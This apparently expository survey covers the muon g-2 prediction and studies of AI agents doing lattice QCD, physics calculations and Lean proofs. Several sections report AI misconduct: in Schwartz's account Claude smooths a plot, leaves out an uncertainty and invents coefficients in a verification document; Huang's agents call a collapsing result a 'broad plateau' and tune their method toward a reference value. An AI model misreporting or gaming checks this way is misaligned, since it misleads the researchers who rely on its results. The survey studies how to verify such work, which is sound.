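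In May 2025, the Theory Initiative replaced its 2020 HVP value of 693.1(4.0) with a lattice average of 713.2(6.1), in units of 10⁻¹⁰. The new value appears in its second white paper, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than a dozen new lattice papers. The rise of 20.1 is five times the 2020 error and 2.8 times the combined error of the two values.

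The Initiative published its new prediction on 28 May, six days before Fermilab announced its final measurement. The blind analyses that went into the average protected the prediction against bias. The timing added little protection, because Fermilab's 2023 result was already public and more precise than the theory.

The final measured average is 11,659,207.15 ± 1.45, and the prediction is 11,659,203.3 ± 6.2. The table shows how the gap between measurement and prediction changed. The 2023 figure is from a talk by Jin, and the last row is the result of using BMW's HVP in the Initiative's prediction.

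| HVP used in the prediction | Measurement | Measured minus predicted | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 693.1 ± 4.0 (electron-positron data) | 2021 | 25.1 ± 5.9 | 4.2 |
| 693.1 ± 4.0 (electron-positron data) | 2023 | 24.9 ± 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 713.2 ± 6.1 (lattice average) | 2025 | 3.8 ± 6.3 | 0.6 |
| 715.1 ± 3.4 (BMW/DMZ) | 2025 | 1.9 ± 3.8 | 0.5 |

The gap closed partly because the theoretical error grew, but the difference itself also fell, from about 25 to 4. If the new prediction is right, an undiscovered particle that adds 25 is excluded by more than three standard deviations, but one that adds 10 would be easily compatible with the measurement. In *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025) estimate that the prediction must become four times as precise to match the experiment's precision.

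### The electron-positron data still disagree

The results of the electron-positron experiments contradict each other too strongly to average, so the Initiative stopped using that route without finding out what was wrong with the old value.

The experiments vary the collision energy in two ways. Some, such as CMD-3 and SND at a collider in Novosibirsk, change the beam energy step by step. Others, such as BaBar and KLOE, keep the beam energy fixed and select collisions in which an electron or positron first radiates a photon, losing energy. In 2023 CMD-3 reported a two-pion rate higher than all previous measurements, including that of its predecessor, CMD-2. A higher rate means a larger HVP, closer to the lattice value. If the whole difference of 20 between the two consensus values came from two-pion production, the older rates would have to be about 4 per cent too low on average.

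Aliberti and colleagues found no scientific grounds for discarding any of the datasets. In September 2025 there was still no complete explanation for the difference between CMD-2 and CMD-3, according to Wright's notes in *Updates from the 8th Plenary Workshop of the Muon g-2 Theory Initiative*. BaBar has since remeasured the two-pion rate with a largely independent method. It has also studied collisions with extra photons, and the results suggest that KLOE and another experiment, BESIII, may have underestimated their errors.

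The experiments disagree about three pions as well as two. The talk *Status of the Experimental Inputs for HVP by SND* (2026) reports three-pion rates that agree with BaBar's but are 7 to 8 per cent, or about two standard deviations, below those of Belle II in Japan.

Few of these experiments used blind analysis, according to a survey talk by Zhang (2025). This makes agreement among the older measurements weaker evidence, for the same reason as with published lattice results, but it does not show that any of the experiments was biased.

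Blum and colleagues note that an unknown effect in the electron-positron collisions could also make the two routes differ. Nobody can test this idea properly yet because the experiments conflict. Decays of the tau, an even heavier relative of the electron, offer another way to measure the HVP, but theorists must first correct for the difference between up and down quarks, and the Initiative has not yet included the result.

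A newer calculation shows the same conflict between lattice and data. In *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026) computed the next-order correction, in which the muon and the quarks exchange additional photons or the photons also create pairs of leptons. The result, −101.57(26)(54) in units of 10⁻¹¹, is 4.6 standard deviations from a 2019 evaluation based on electron-positron data from before CMD-3. The white paper's figure, −99.6(1.3), still comes from electron-positron data but has a larger error to allow for the conflict, and the lattice result is only 1.4 standard deviations below it.

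The disagreement of 4.6 is sharper than the one in the full HVP, partly because the calculation is easier. Two large contributions to the correction nearly cancel at long times, where the noise is worst. But the result does not independently confirm the lattice side, because Beltran and colleagues, who belong to the Mainz group, used the same kind of correlation C(t) as in their earlier HVP work, with a different weight. An error in C(t) would affect both results. The correction is also so small that adopting the new value would lower the predicted anomaly by only 0.2 in the units of the tables.

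### Plans from the 2026 workshop

At the Theory Initiative's August 2026 meeting at the University of Connecticut, Lahert (2026) presented *HVP Update from Fermilab Lattice, HPQCD and MILC*, which described a further calculation of the whole HVP. The three collaborations planned to finish it by the end of the year. They blind each part of the calculation independently, and Lahert's new results were still multiplied by hidden factors.

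Lahert's slides also show how much the result depends on the length scale. The three collaborations' published value for the light-quark part of the full HVP is 655.2 ± 4.5 with the Ω mass, 651.7 ± 4.1 with the pion's decay rate, and 656.9 ± 3.9 with a length taken from the white paper. The largest difference, 5.2 ± 3.3, may be due to chance, but it is bigger than BMW's quoted total error. Choosing the scale blind does not remove this uncertainty.

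In its closing slides, the Muon g-2 Theory Initiative (2026) listed scale setting among the topics for further comparison between lattice groups. For the electron-positron experiments, it proposed common standards for blind analysis and online seminars to scrutinise new results. It aims to publish its next white paper in about three to four years.

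## Tests of AI systems that carry out scientific calculations

AI agents now write lattice programs, analyse lattice data and do the algebra that lattice results depend on. In most studies of these agents, someone already had the answer, so researchers could measure how often the agents made mistakes. Those error rates apply only to problems that people have already solved. In the other studies nobody had the answer, and researchers had to look for mistakes with consistency checks and independent calculations, as lattice groups do. These studies show whether people can find the errors in a new result.

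### Lattice programs compared with an expert's

LQCDMaster, an agent from July 2026, turns a plain-language request into a program that measures a quantity on stored gauge configurations (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026, *LQCDMASTER*). A language model drafts a plan, a separate step criticises it, and a physicist can review it. The agent then writes the program and does a test run.

The quark algebra is especially easy to get wrong. A program must add up every way of pairing the quarks it creates at one time with the quarks it removes at another, and each pairing has its own sign and arrangement of spin and colour indices. A proton has two up quarks and one down quark, which gives 2! × 1! = 2 pairings. The deuteron has three up quarks and three down quarks, which gives 3! × 3! = 36. The triton (one proton and two neutrons) has 4! × 5! = 2,880. With one wrong sign or index, the program still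 runs but computes the wrong quantity. The designers therefore assigned this step to an ordinary deterministic program. The language model specifies the particles and operators, and the program lists the pairings and returns the formula.

Gao and colleagues tested the agent on 70 tasks, all on one ensemble with a lattice spacing of 0.105 fm. An expert had written a program by hand for each task. The agent's program and the expert's read the same configurations, so statistical error could not make their results differ, and a match required agreement to about 10⁻¹². The table gives the number of matches with each of two language models. Two-point functions are the correlations that yield masses, and three-point functions add a current, as in the calculation of the axial charge.

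| Quantity | Tasks | Matches, GPT-5.4 | Matches, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local two-point functions | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Non-local two-point functions | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Loops of gluon links | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Meson three-point functions | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| Baryon three-point functions | 15 | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 70 | 63 | 56 |

With GPT-5.4, three of the seven mismatches were only in the overall sign, which is a matter of convention. The other four were real errors, all in baryon three-point functions. These four programs had passed the automatic checks and the test run, and the errors showed up only in the comparison with the expert's program. Such errors are silent failures, in which the program finishes and gives plausible output without warning the user.

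For a new quantity there would be no expert program, but other checks could still find some of these errors. One of GPT-5.4's four errors concerned the vector current of the proton. At zero momentum transfer this current measures the number of quarks, so the result for up quarks must be twice the result for down quarks, apart from noise and discretisation errors. Comparing the output with that of a second program would also help. DeepSeek's version made only one real error in the baryon three-point functions, so it shared at most one of GPT-5.4's four, and the comparison would have exposed at least three. The comparison would not have tested the pairing tool, which both versions used.

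Most of DeepSeek's errors in the meson three-point functions arose because the model had specified the wrong kinds of quark. The deterministic tool can then return a correct formula for the wrong process, which is a failure of fidelity.

### Published analyses repeated by an agent

Other agents work on the next stage, the data analysis. Tan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Extraction of Collins–Soper Kernel from Lattice QCD*, used an agent called PhysMaster to compute a quantity that describes how the sideways motion of quarks in a fast-moving particle changes with energy. Physicists need this quantity, the Collins-Soper kernel K, to combine experiments done at different energies. On the lattice they compute a function f for a pion at two momenta, P₁ and P₂, and then

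K = ln[H₂f₁/(H₁f₂)] / ln(P₁/P₂),

where the factors H₁ and H₂ come from perturbation theory.

PhysMaster started from correlations that an earlier project had computed and analysed by hand. It chose the time ranges for the fits, renormalised the results, replaced the noisy tails with smooth curves and extrapolated to infinite momentum. The analysis took a few hours instead of months, and its result agreed with the earlier one and with perturbation theory.

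The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. PhysMaster's library contained the earlier results, and one component used that library to score intermediate steps, which could have biased the search towards the known answer. Perturbation theory also constrained the final fit at separations below 0.3 fm, which partly guaranteed agreement there. A normalisation error common to f₁ and f₂ would have gone unnoticed because it would have cancelled in the formula. A fault in the shared data would also have gone unnoticed, as in any reanalysis.

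*LaMET-Agent* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) leaves less to the language model. The agent calculates how a particle's momentum is shared among its quarks. Fixed programs do all the arithmetic, and the model only answers limited questions, such as which time range to fit or how many excited states to include. The software checks the form of each answer and records every step. The agent reproduced four published analyses, two of the momentum distribution of quarks in the pion and two of related quantities in the pion and kaon.

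People have also gone wrong on the limited questions when calculating the axial charge. An agent that follows experts' rules of thumb can reproduce their published results, including any errors those rules cause. A fairer test would use data with no published analysis. *Towards Precision-Controlled Partonic Structures from First Principles* (2026) notes that lattice groups hold sets of correlations that they have never fully analysed or released.

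Agents have also repeated measurements using data from particle detectors. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) presents nine automated analyses from a group at MIT and CERN. Four use data from ALEPH and four from DELPHI, two detectors at an electron-positron collider that CERN closed in 2000. The ninth uses data from CMS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider. The agents' measurements included the mass of the Z boson, the number of light neutrino types and the rate at which Higgs bosons decay into pairs of tau particles.

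Physicists have known for decades that there are three light neutrino types. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) reports that the agents received a dataset and a collection of earlier papers, and they could have found such values in those papers. A match with a known value therefore shows that an agent can assemble a working analysis, but not that it would have reached the right value without knowing what to aim for. The group also measured the pattern of radiation inside sprays of particles with both ALEPH and DELPHI data. Comparing the two results can reveal a mistake in handling one detector's data, but not a mistake in a method that both analyses used. When the group released the results, neither peer reviewers nor the experimental collaborations had examined them.

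### Silent failures and hidden answers

Silent failures are common outside lattice QCD too. In *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks that involved reproducing figures from 21 published papers. The models they used are now well out of date, and many of the programs did not run. Some that did run contained the wrong physics. In one task, the best of these models wrote one version of the program with the wrong number of particles and another with an energy operator that broke a basic rule of quantum mechanics.

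Deng and colleagues added two kinds of test that need no answer key. One alters the program so that it simulates a case where a physical principle fixes the outcome. The other raises the numerical precision until the result stops changing. The first resembles the exact tests that lattice theorists use, and the second resembles their continuum extrapolations.

In *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, Yang (2026) measured how much such checks can achieve. In Yang's system, one agent turns a request into a written specification of the equations, boundary conditions, starting conditions, outputs and required accuracy. Before any program runs, a second agent, the Judge, applies five checks, including whether the units are consistent, whether the problem has a unique and stable solution, and whether the numerical method will converge to it. After the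 run, the Judge tests whether the solution obeys conservation laws, symmetries and physical limits.

Yang ran the system on 134 problems from 12 fields. Without the Judge, 56 (42 per cent) ended in a silent failure. The checks before the run reduced this to 8, and the checks afterwards to 2, or 1.5 per cent. Both remaining failures occurred at points where the solution splits into branches, as when a compressed column can buckle to either side. The program followed the wrong branch, and the Judge detected no error because the equations can hold equally well there.

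Yang had used 12 of the 134 problems to develop the Judge and had designed another 50 to be difficult for it, so a typical user should not expect rates of 42 per cent and 1.5 per cent. The other 72 are better evidence. Twelve outside scientists each submitted six problems that they had already solved in their own research, and a coordinator from outside Yang's company collected them all before the system ran any. Yang had also fixed the criteria for success in advance.

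The system solved 64 of the 72 problems, with warnings from the Judge on 6 of them. It rejected 3 problems that had no well-defined solution and 2 whose wording was ambiguous. It ran out of memory on 2 more and gave a wrong answer to 1. Without the Judge, about 34 of the 72 answers were wrong. With one wrong answer in 72, the true error rate could be as high as 7.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

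The Judge's error bounds hold only if the specification describes the right problem, and a language model writes the specification. In 20 of the deliberately difficult cases, the model wrote wrong equations four times. Yang reports in one place that the Judge caught all four errors and in another that it caught three quarters of them. Yang, the sole author, works for the company developing the system and declares this conflict of interest in the paper.

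### When the answer key is wrong

Yang's outside scientists decided what counted as correct. Physicists did the same for *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026), a test of 50 research calculations whose answers they had not published. The problems came from specialists across theoretical physics. Many are variations on a recent paper, such as the same calculation in a different number of dimensions. A leading expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. Every answer is a number or set of numbers that would be hard to guess.

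The agents worked alone, once with access to the web and once without.

| Model | Correct with web access | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each agent attempted each problem only once under each condition, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. No agent solved the one problem that Astra missed with web access. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the intended solution relied partly on a play on the wording. The weaker models also made mistakes of a more ordinary kind. In a problem about four dimensions, Gemini and GLM used a published formula that holds only in five. Opus once took the starting conditions from a related paper, although the problem specified different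 ones.

Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When consulted, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions to those problems, and after the corrections all of these answers were right. The wording of two other problems had left a convention open, so the answer key now allows each choice the agents made.

An expert's answer is therefore also a calculation that can be wrong. Suppose that the expert's answer key is wrong on 8 per cent of problems and the agent on 2 per cent, and that they never make the same mistake. They will disagree on about 10 per cent of the problems, and the agent will be right in roughly four out of five of those cases. The agent would score only 90 per cent against this key, and readers could not tell from the score alone that it was more accurate than the expert.

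Chandra and colleagues were able to resolve the disagreements because the experts could recheck their own derivations. But this procedure finds only errors that cause a disagreement. If an expert and an agent rely on the same faulty formula, their answers match and nobody rechecks them. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely. To estimate how common shared errors are, someone would have to rederive a random sample of the matching answers.

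Astra's 49 correct answers out of 50 are good evidence that it can do new calculations of a familiar kind, because the solutions were unpublished. A user with a new problem would still need a way to tell whether Astra's answer was one of the rare wrong ones.

### Reproducing a published value first

A new problem may resemble one that already has a published answer. Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous research*, built a system that must reproduce published values before it calculates anything new. In about six days, its agents searched 11,083 recent papers on the physics of materials, chose a topic, did the calculations and wrote a manuscript on how certain magnetic crystals become more strongly magnetised when deformed.

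The system considered five topics and chose this one partly because it had published values to reproduce. An earlier version had no rule calling for such values. It chose a topic without comparable results and wrote about 1,200 lines of new code, which it could test only on simplified models. Later review sessions rejected its main result.

One value the agent had to reproduce was the magnetisation that orbiting electrons produce in manganese telluride. A published calculation gave 0.176, in the standard atomic unit per crystal cell. The agent's first result was about 0.43, with the opposite sign. The agent rated its confidence as high because the components that symmetry forbids were close to zero. This test cannot detect an error in the overall size of the result, just as Creutz's equality cannot detect a wrong coefficient in the action. In a new session, with instructions to look for faults,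 the agent found the published value, compared it with the first result and withdrew the high rating.

Huang also ran the system without the reproduction step. The agents had the same instructions and tools, and the published value, 0.176, was in their files. They obtained 0.066 and never compared it with the published value in four rounds of review. When they varied a technical setting, the result fell from 0.140 to 0.005, which an agent described as a broad plateau. Huang concludes that making the reference value available is not enough and that a system has to force the comparison. This conclusion is based on one run with the step and one without.

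Even the forced comparison was flawed, because the agents adjusted their method to match a faulty published value. Their result came within 10 per cent of that value, but on a finer numerical grid it was off by 70 per cent, and the system did not certify that it had converged. Huang later found that the published value itself had not converged and depended on particular technical choices. HPQCD had a similar problem with the D_s meson, where an inaccurate value of the length r₁ affected a calculation that had passed every other test.

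Faulty reference values may be common. In a companion study that Huang summarises, an agent repeated calculations from 111 published papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly 42 per cent of them. Nearly all of these concerns emerged only when the agent ran the calculations, not when it read the papers. The concerns are not confirmed errors, but they are a reason to calibrate on several independent values instead of one.

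### Calculations with no answer to compare

LQCDMaster has also produced a result that nobody had computed before. Gao and colleagues asked it to calculate a quantity that describes the quarks in a meson, using a diagonal path through the grid where earlier work had used straight ones. They compared the result with that of a separately written program on the same ensemble, and the two agreed within statistical errors. This standard is much looser than the benchmark's 10⁻¹². An error as large as those in the four silent failures could be noticeable, but a small one could go undetected within the statistical errors.

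*Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) gives the most detailed account of errors in a new calculation. In December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 on a calculation of the C-parameter, which measures the shape of the spray of particles from an electron-positron collision. Anthropic has since replaced that model with stronger ones. Schwartz gave only written instructions and never edited a file. At one point in the C-parameter's distribution, the usual series of corrections fails, and physicists must add up infinitely many terms.

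After three days, Claude had produced a professional-looking 20-page draft whose curves agreed with a simulation. Schwartz then found errors in it, including the following.

| Error | How Schwartz found it |
|---|---|
| Claude left one source of uncertainty out of a plot and smoothed the curve | The plot looked too good, and Schwartz checked how Claude had made it |
| The central formula came from a different physical system | Several hours of checking, after Schwartz had missed it at first |
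| The draft stated that an effect grew linearly when it was quadratic | The set-up looked wrong, so Schwartz asked for a derivation from scratch |
| A document that was meant to verify the formulas contained invented coefficients | Schwartz compared it with the paper |
| The code used a simplified formula that passed one check automatically | Hours of debugging |
| Some terms were missing | Schwartz went through results that Claude, GPT and Gemini had all accepted |

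The wrong central formula was the most serious error, because every later result depended on it. It is the same kind of mistake as using a five-dimensional formula in four dimensions, but here there was no answer key to check it against. After Schwartz identified the faulty part, Claude derived a correct replacement.

Schwartz requested standard checks, and each revealed further mistakes in the equations or the code. The result must not depend on an arbitrary energy scale that enters the calculation, and the first terms of its expansion in powers of the coupling must match the known series. Claude ran these checks only when told to, and each took about five minutes.

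The project took two weeks and 50 to 60 hours of Schwartz's time. He estimates it would have taken three to five months without AI. The published result is a testable prediction, and Schwartz vouches for it after many checks, but the account mentions no independent calculation of the whole result. The project is also a single case, and its supervisor chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself.

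Lattice results for weak decays need conversion factors before theorists can combine them with calculations done in continuous space-time. In *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory*, Lundstrum and co-workers (2026) used Claude to compute these factors. They divided the work into short pieces of code, tested each on cases they had solved by hand, and left as much of the algebra as possible to established programs. They also had an independent calculation available for comparison.

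They kept a parameter ξ in the formulas. It reflects an arbitrary choice in how gluons are described, so in a correct calculation the divergent terms could not depend on it once a known factor was removed. They also checked that terms containing the particles' momenta had no divergences, and compared the remaining divergences with published ones. Every check exposed problems. For example, Claude had used four-dimensional algebra in some steps and a different version in others. Lundstrum attributes these errors to gaps in the instructions, which Claude had filled with wrong assumptions, and reports very few slips in the algebra.

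A collaborator had done the same calculation without Claude. Once the checks were complete, the two sets of results agreed fully on the first comparison. This is strong evidence, because nobody could have adjusted one result to match the other. The two calculations could still share a mistake in the method, because they used the same theoretical definitions.

A second, harder calculation has less support. Lundstrum's group tested fewer of the intermediate steps and relied more on checks of the final result. One of these checks showed that the answer grew too quickly with the mass of the charm quark, because Claude had used two symbols for that mass. The divergent terms matched published values, and so did the rest of the result when the external momentum was zero. But the conversion factors require non-zero momentum, for which there was no published result. Lundstrum reports no separate calculation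 for that case.

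## AI-written proofs and machine checking

Lundstrum's second calculation was hard to check because nobody had published an answer to compare it with. Checking a mathematical proof does not require a published answer. If its author writes every step in a formal language, a program can check the whole proof, however long it is.

### How a proof assistant works

The proof assistant that most AI developers use is Lean. A user states a theorem in Lean's language and supplies a proof, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. Take the claim that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. One proof has four steps:

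1. For n = 0 the expression is 0, which 6 divides.
2. Going from n to n + 1 adds 3n(n + 1) to the expression.
3. Either n or n + 1 is even, so 6 divides 3n(n + 1).
4. If 6 divides the expression for n, it therefore also divides it for n + 1, and so on for every natural number.

A human reader accepts step 2 after a little algebra. In Lean, the author must break the step down until every piece follows from a rule or from a theorem that the kernel has already checked. Many of these theorems come from a shared library called Mathlib. If step 2 had a wrong sign, the kernel would reject the proof.

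The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. An AI may fail thousands of times before a proof passes, but those failures don't make the successful proof weaker, just as the accept step in a lattice simulation corrects for a bad proposer. Users can still cheat by skipping a proof with the keyword "sorry" or by adding an axiom that makes the theorem easy. A single Lean command lists everything a theorem assumes, so a reader can rule out both.

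The reader must then understand the theorem's statement and the definitions in it, but not the proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Reading it at one line a second would take five months without a break. The statement fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

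### The release of 6 October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

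OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean would have rejected the faulty step, but fewer than half of the results in the release came with Lean proofs.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) cites OpenAI's repository as saying that about 42 per cent of "top-line results", not of manuscripts, have Lean proofs. OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them, so a later count could be higher.

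The repository includes a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The number of attempts makes this warning more serious. If the model wrote convincing but wrong proofs for about 3,600 problems, and OpenAI's own review missed 1 per cent of them, about 36 of the 372 published results would be wrong, nearly a tenth. Checking proofs in Lean removes this risk, because Lean rejects a wrong proof however many others the model has tried.

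Researchers outside OpenAI have started to look for errors in the company's written proofs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI verifier that examined 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. The verifier reported non-trivial mistakes in all 11 without using a proof assistant. These preprints are not a random sample, and a theorem can be true even if its proof contains a mistake. Still, the paper suggests that human experts might need substantial effort to find these mistakes, so reading several hundred manuscripts closely could take a long time.

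Some researchers objected that OpenAI had kept the model closed. This also prevents outsiders from rerunning it on the same problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians who advise the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences where people can study the major results.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

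A result with a Lean proof still needs a check that the formal theorem matches the claim in the paper. Eigner, Süli and Hollós distinguish the claim, which an author states in a paper, from the artefact, which the computer runs and which may be a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation. The tool then returns a verdict, such as "proof accepted" or "converged". If the tool is reliable, its verdict is right about the artefact, but it cannot check fidelity, which is whether the artefact matches the claim.

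Eigner and colleagues tested this on the claim that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 means exactly 37/100 and true if it is a rounded figure. Their system wrote a separate formal statement for each reading, and Lean proved the first false and the second true. Only whoever made the claim can decide which reading applies.

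A formal proof can also establish the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper, in which case the paper's argument may still be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a proof with the correct factors, which Lean accepted.

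They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds m derivatives of a function in terms of m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest statement in the Lean code requires m + 5. The written argument leads to a sum over frequencies k whose terms shrink as 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is fast enough to converge in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a sum whose terms shrink as 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, which requires one more derivative. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

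Neither difference casts doubt on the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The differences matter to anyone who wants to reuse the lemma, because the machine-checked proof does not cover the stronger version in the paper.

An error in the formal statement itself is more serious. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 declarations that Lean had accepted. For one book, the project reported formalising 56 per cent of the target statements. Jack McCarthy examined that book and could not find a formalised target statement without a fatal error.

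### Why no program can always judge fidelity

It would be convenient if another program could compare the formal statement with the original text. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can do this in every case. They imagine a textbook that lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in k + 1 variables. For polynomial number e on the list, the author defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

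pₑ(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. The author then sets rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if nₑ exists. If it does not, a faithful translator must refuse to translate the remark.

Lean may not reveal the problem. For example, the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n equals zero at x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so nₑ does not exist. But a function in Lean must return a value for every input, and Mathlib's infimum function, which gives the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function therefore sets nₑ to 0 and rₑ to 1. Lean accepts the identity, which is true for any number, and does not flag that nₑ does not exist.

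For k ≥ 9, no program can determine for every e whether nₑ exists. The proof uses a result from work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which says that for any computer program, one can write a polynomial with nine unknowns whose equation has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. For that polynomial, nₑ exists exactly when the program never stops on at least one input.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a given program stops on a given input. The question about nₑ is harder. Someone with a device that could answer every question of Turing's kind could ask it about the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find any input on which the program runs for ever. But if the program stops on every input, they would never finish asking. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other way of using the device would always work. They also show that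 the problem becomes harder without limit as the definitions become more complicated.

This theorem concerns the worst case and does not imply that ordinary statements are hard to translate. A translator may also answer "undecided" or add the condition "if nₑ exists", which shows the reader what still needs proof. Many real mistranslations are much simpler. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a translator that replaces "odd" with "prime" in "there are infinitely many odd numbers". The new sentence is also a theorem, so Lean accepts its proof. The mistake is easy to spot, but someone has to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches the original. Eigner and colleagues would therefore have people make such decisions at fixed points.

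### The existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory

How hard it is to check a formal statement against the original depends on the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. Its Lean proof came out on 20 November 2026 with a four-page note by Levent Alpöge, which *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) cites. An expert can compare a formal version of such a short statement with the original fairly quickly, but it is much harder to state formally that a quantum theory exists.

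Yang and Mills wrote down their type of theory in 1954 (4gravitons, 2026, *Yang-Mills Exists*). The theory of gluons is one example. Physicists had used it for decades, but nobody had proved that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. The other half, the mass gap, is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

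In late October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved the first half. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that the company asked an outside team to understand and verify the proof, explain it, check whether it credited earlier work, and decide how to publish it. Its members were Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Gross, who chaired the team, shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and Jaffe had co-written the official description of the prize problem.

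The five did not have to check the formal proof line by line, because Lean had done so. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement of 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were checking whether the definitions and the problem statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and comparing the formal version with the informal one. Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that on 9 November they announced they would post the proof online, though a part was still missing.

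This work was necessary because, according to their statement of 25 November, the formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem that required only some quantum theory with the right symmetries, for example, might also hold for particles that never interact. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Lean had correctly verified the first theorem, but it took people who knew the physics to notice that the theorem fell short of the announcement.

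They also found that the proof does not properly credit the earlier work its construction is based on. Lean cannot detect this kind of fault, because inadequate credit does not make a proof invalid.

Many people had criticised the five for withholding the proof during their review. The five replied that the weak theorem and the missing credit were good arguments for a short, fixed delay, but that physicists as a community should decide on such a policy, and that they will not delay releases until that happens. On 25 November they published all the remaining OpenAI material they had, marked as unassessed. OpenAI's claims go well beyond gluons. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP), mentions claims about the existence of quantum chromodynamics, which includes quarks, and extensions of the Standard Model. The finished assessment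 covers only the first submission, on pure Yang–Mills theory.

The Yang–Mills proof establishes mathematically that the continuum theory of gluons exists, as lattice theorists had always assumed, but it does not verify any numerical lattice result. It concerns a theory without quarks, so it does not cover full QCD. Proving that a theory exists also does not give the value of any quantity in it, or a bound on the error of a simulation with a lattice spacing of 0.048 fm.

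### What could be certified in a lattice calculation

A formal proof takes far less work to check than to find. Certifying the hadronic vacuum polarisation this way would require a manageable proof that bounds an integral over more than 12 billion variables, and nobody knows of one. Lattice groups instead estimate the integral by sampling, so they can only show that a large error is unlikely.

Even this is difficult to prove. For N independent samples of a quantity between 0 and 1, the chance that the average is off by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2Nε²). With 5,000 samples and ε = 0.02, the chance is below 4 per cent. But successive gauge configurations are correlated, so a proof would also need an upper limit on how long the correlations last. Lüscher noted that the limits mathematicians have proved are astronomically large.

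Proof assistants could still certify parts of a lattice calculation.

| Part of the calculation | What Lean could certify | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling rule | The accept step preserves the correct distribution | Whether a finite run has sampled every important region |
| Quark algebra | The formula contains every pairing with the right sign | Whether the user specified the right particles |
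| Linear equations | An upper limit on the error of a solution | Whether the equations come from the right action |
| Conversion factors from perturbation theory | The algebra at each order | The size of the missing orders |
| Continuum extrapolation | The result follows from the data and an assumed formula | Whether the formula is right |

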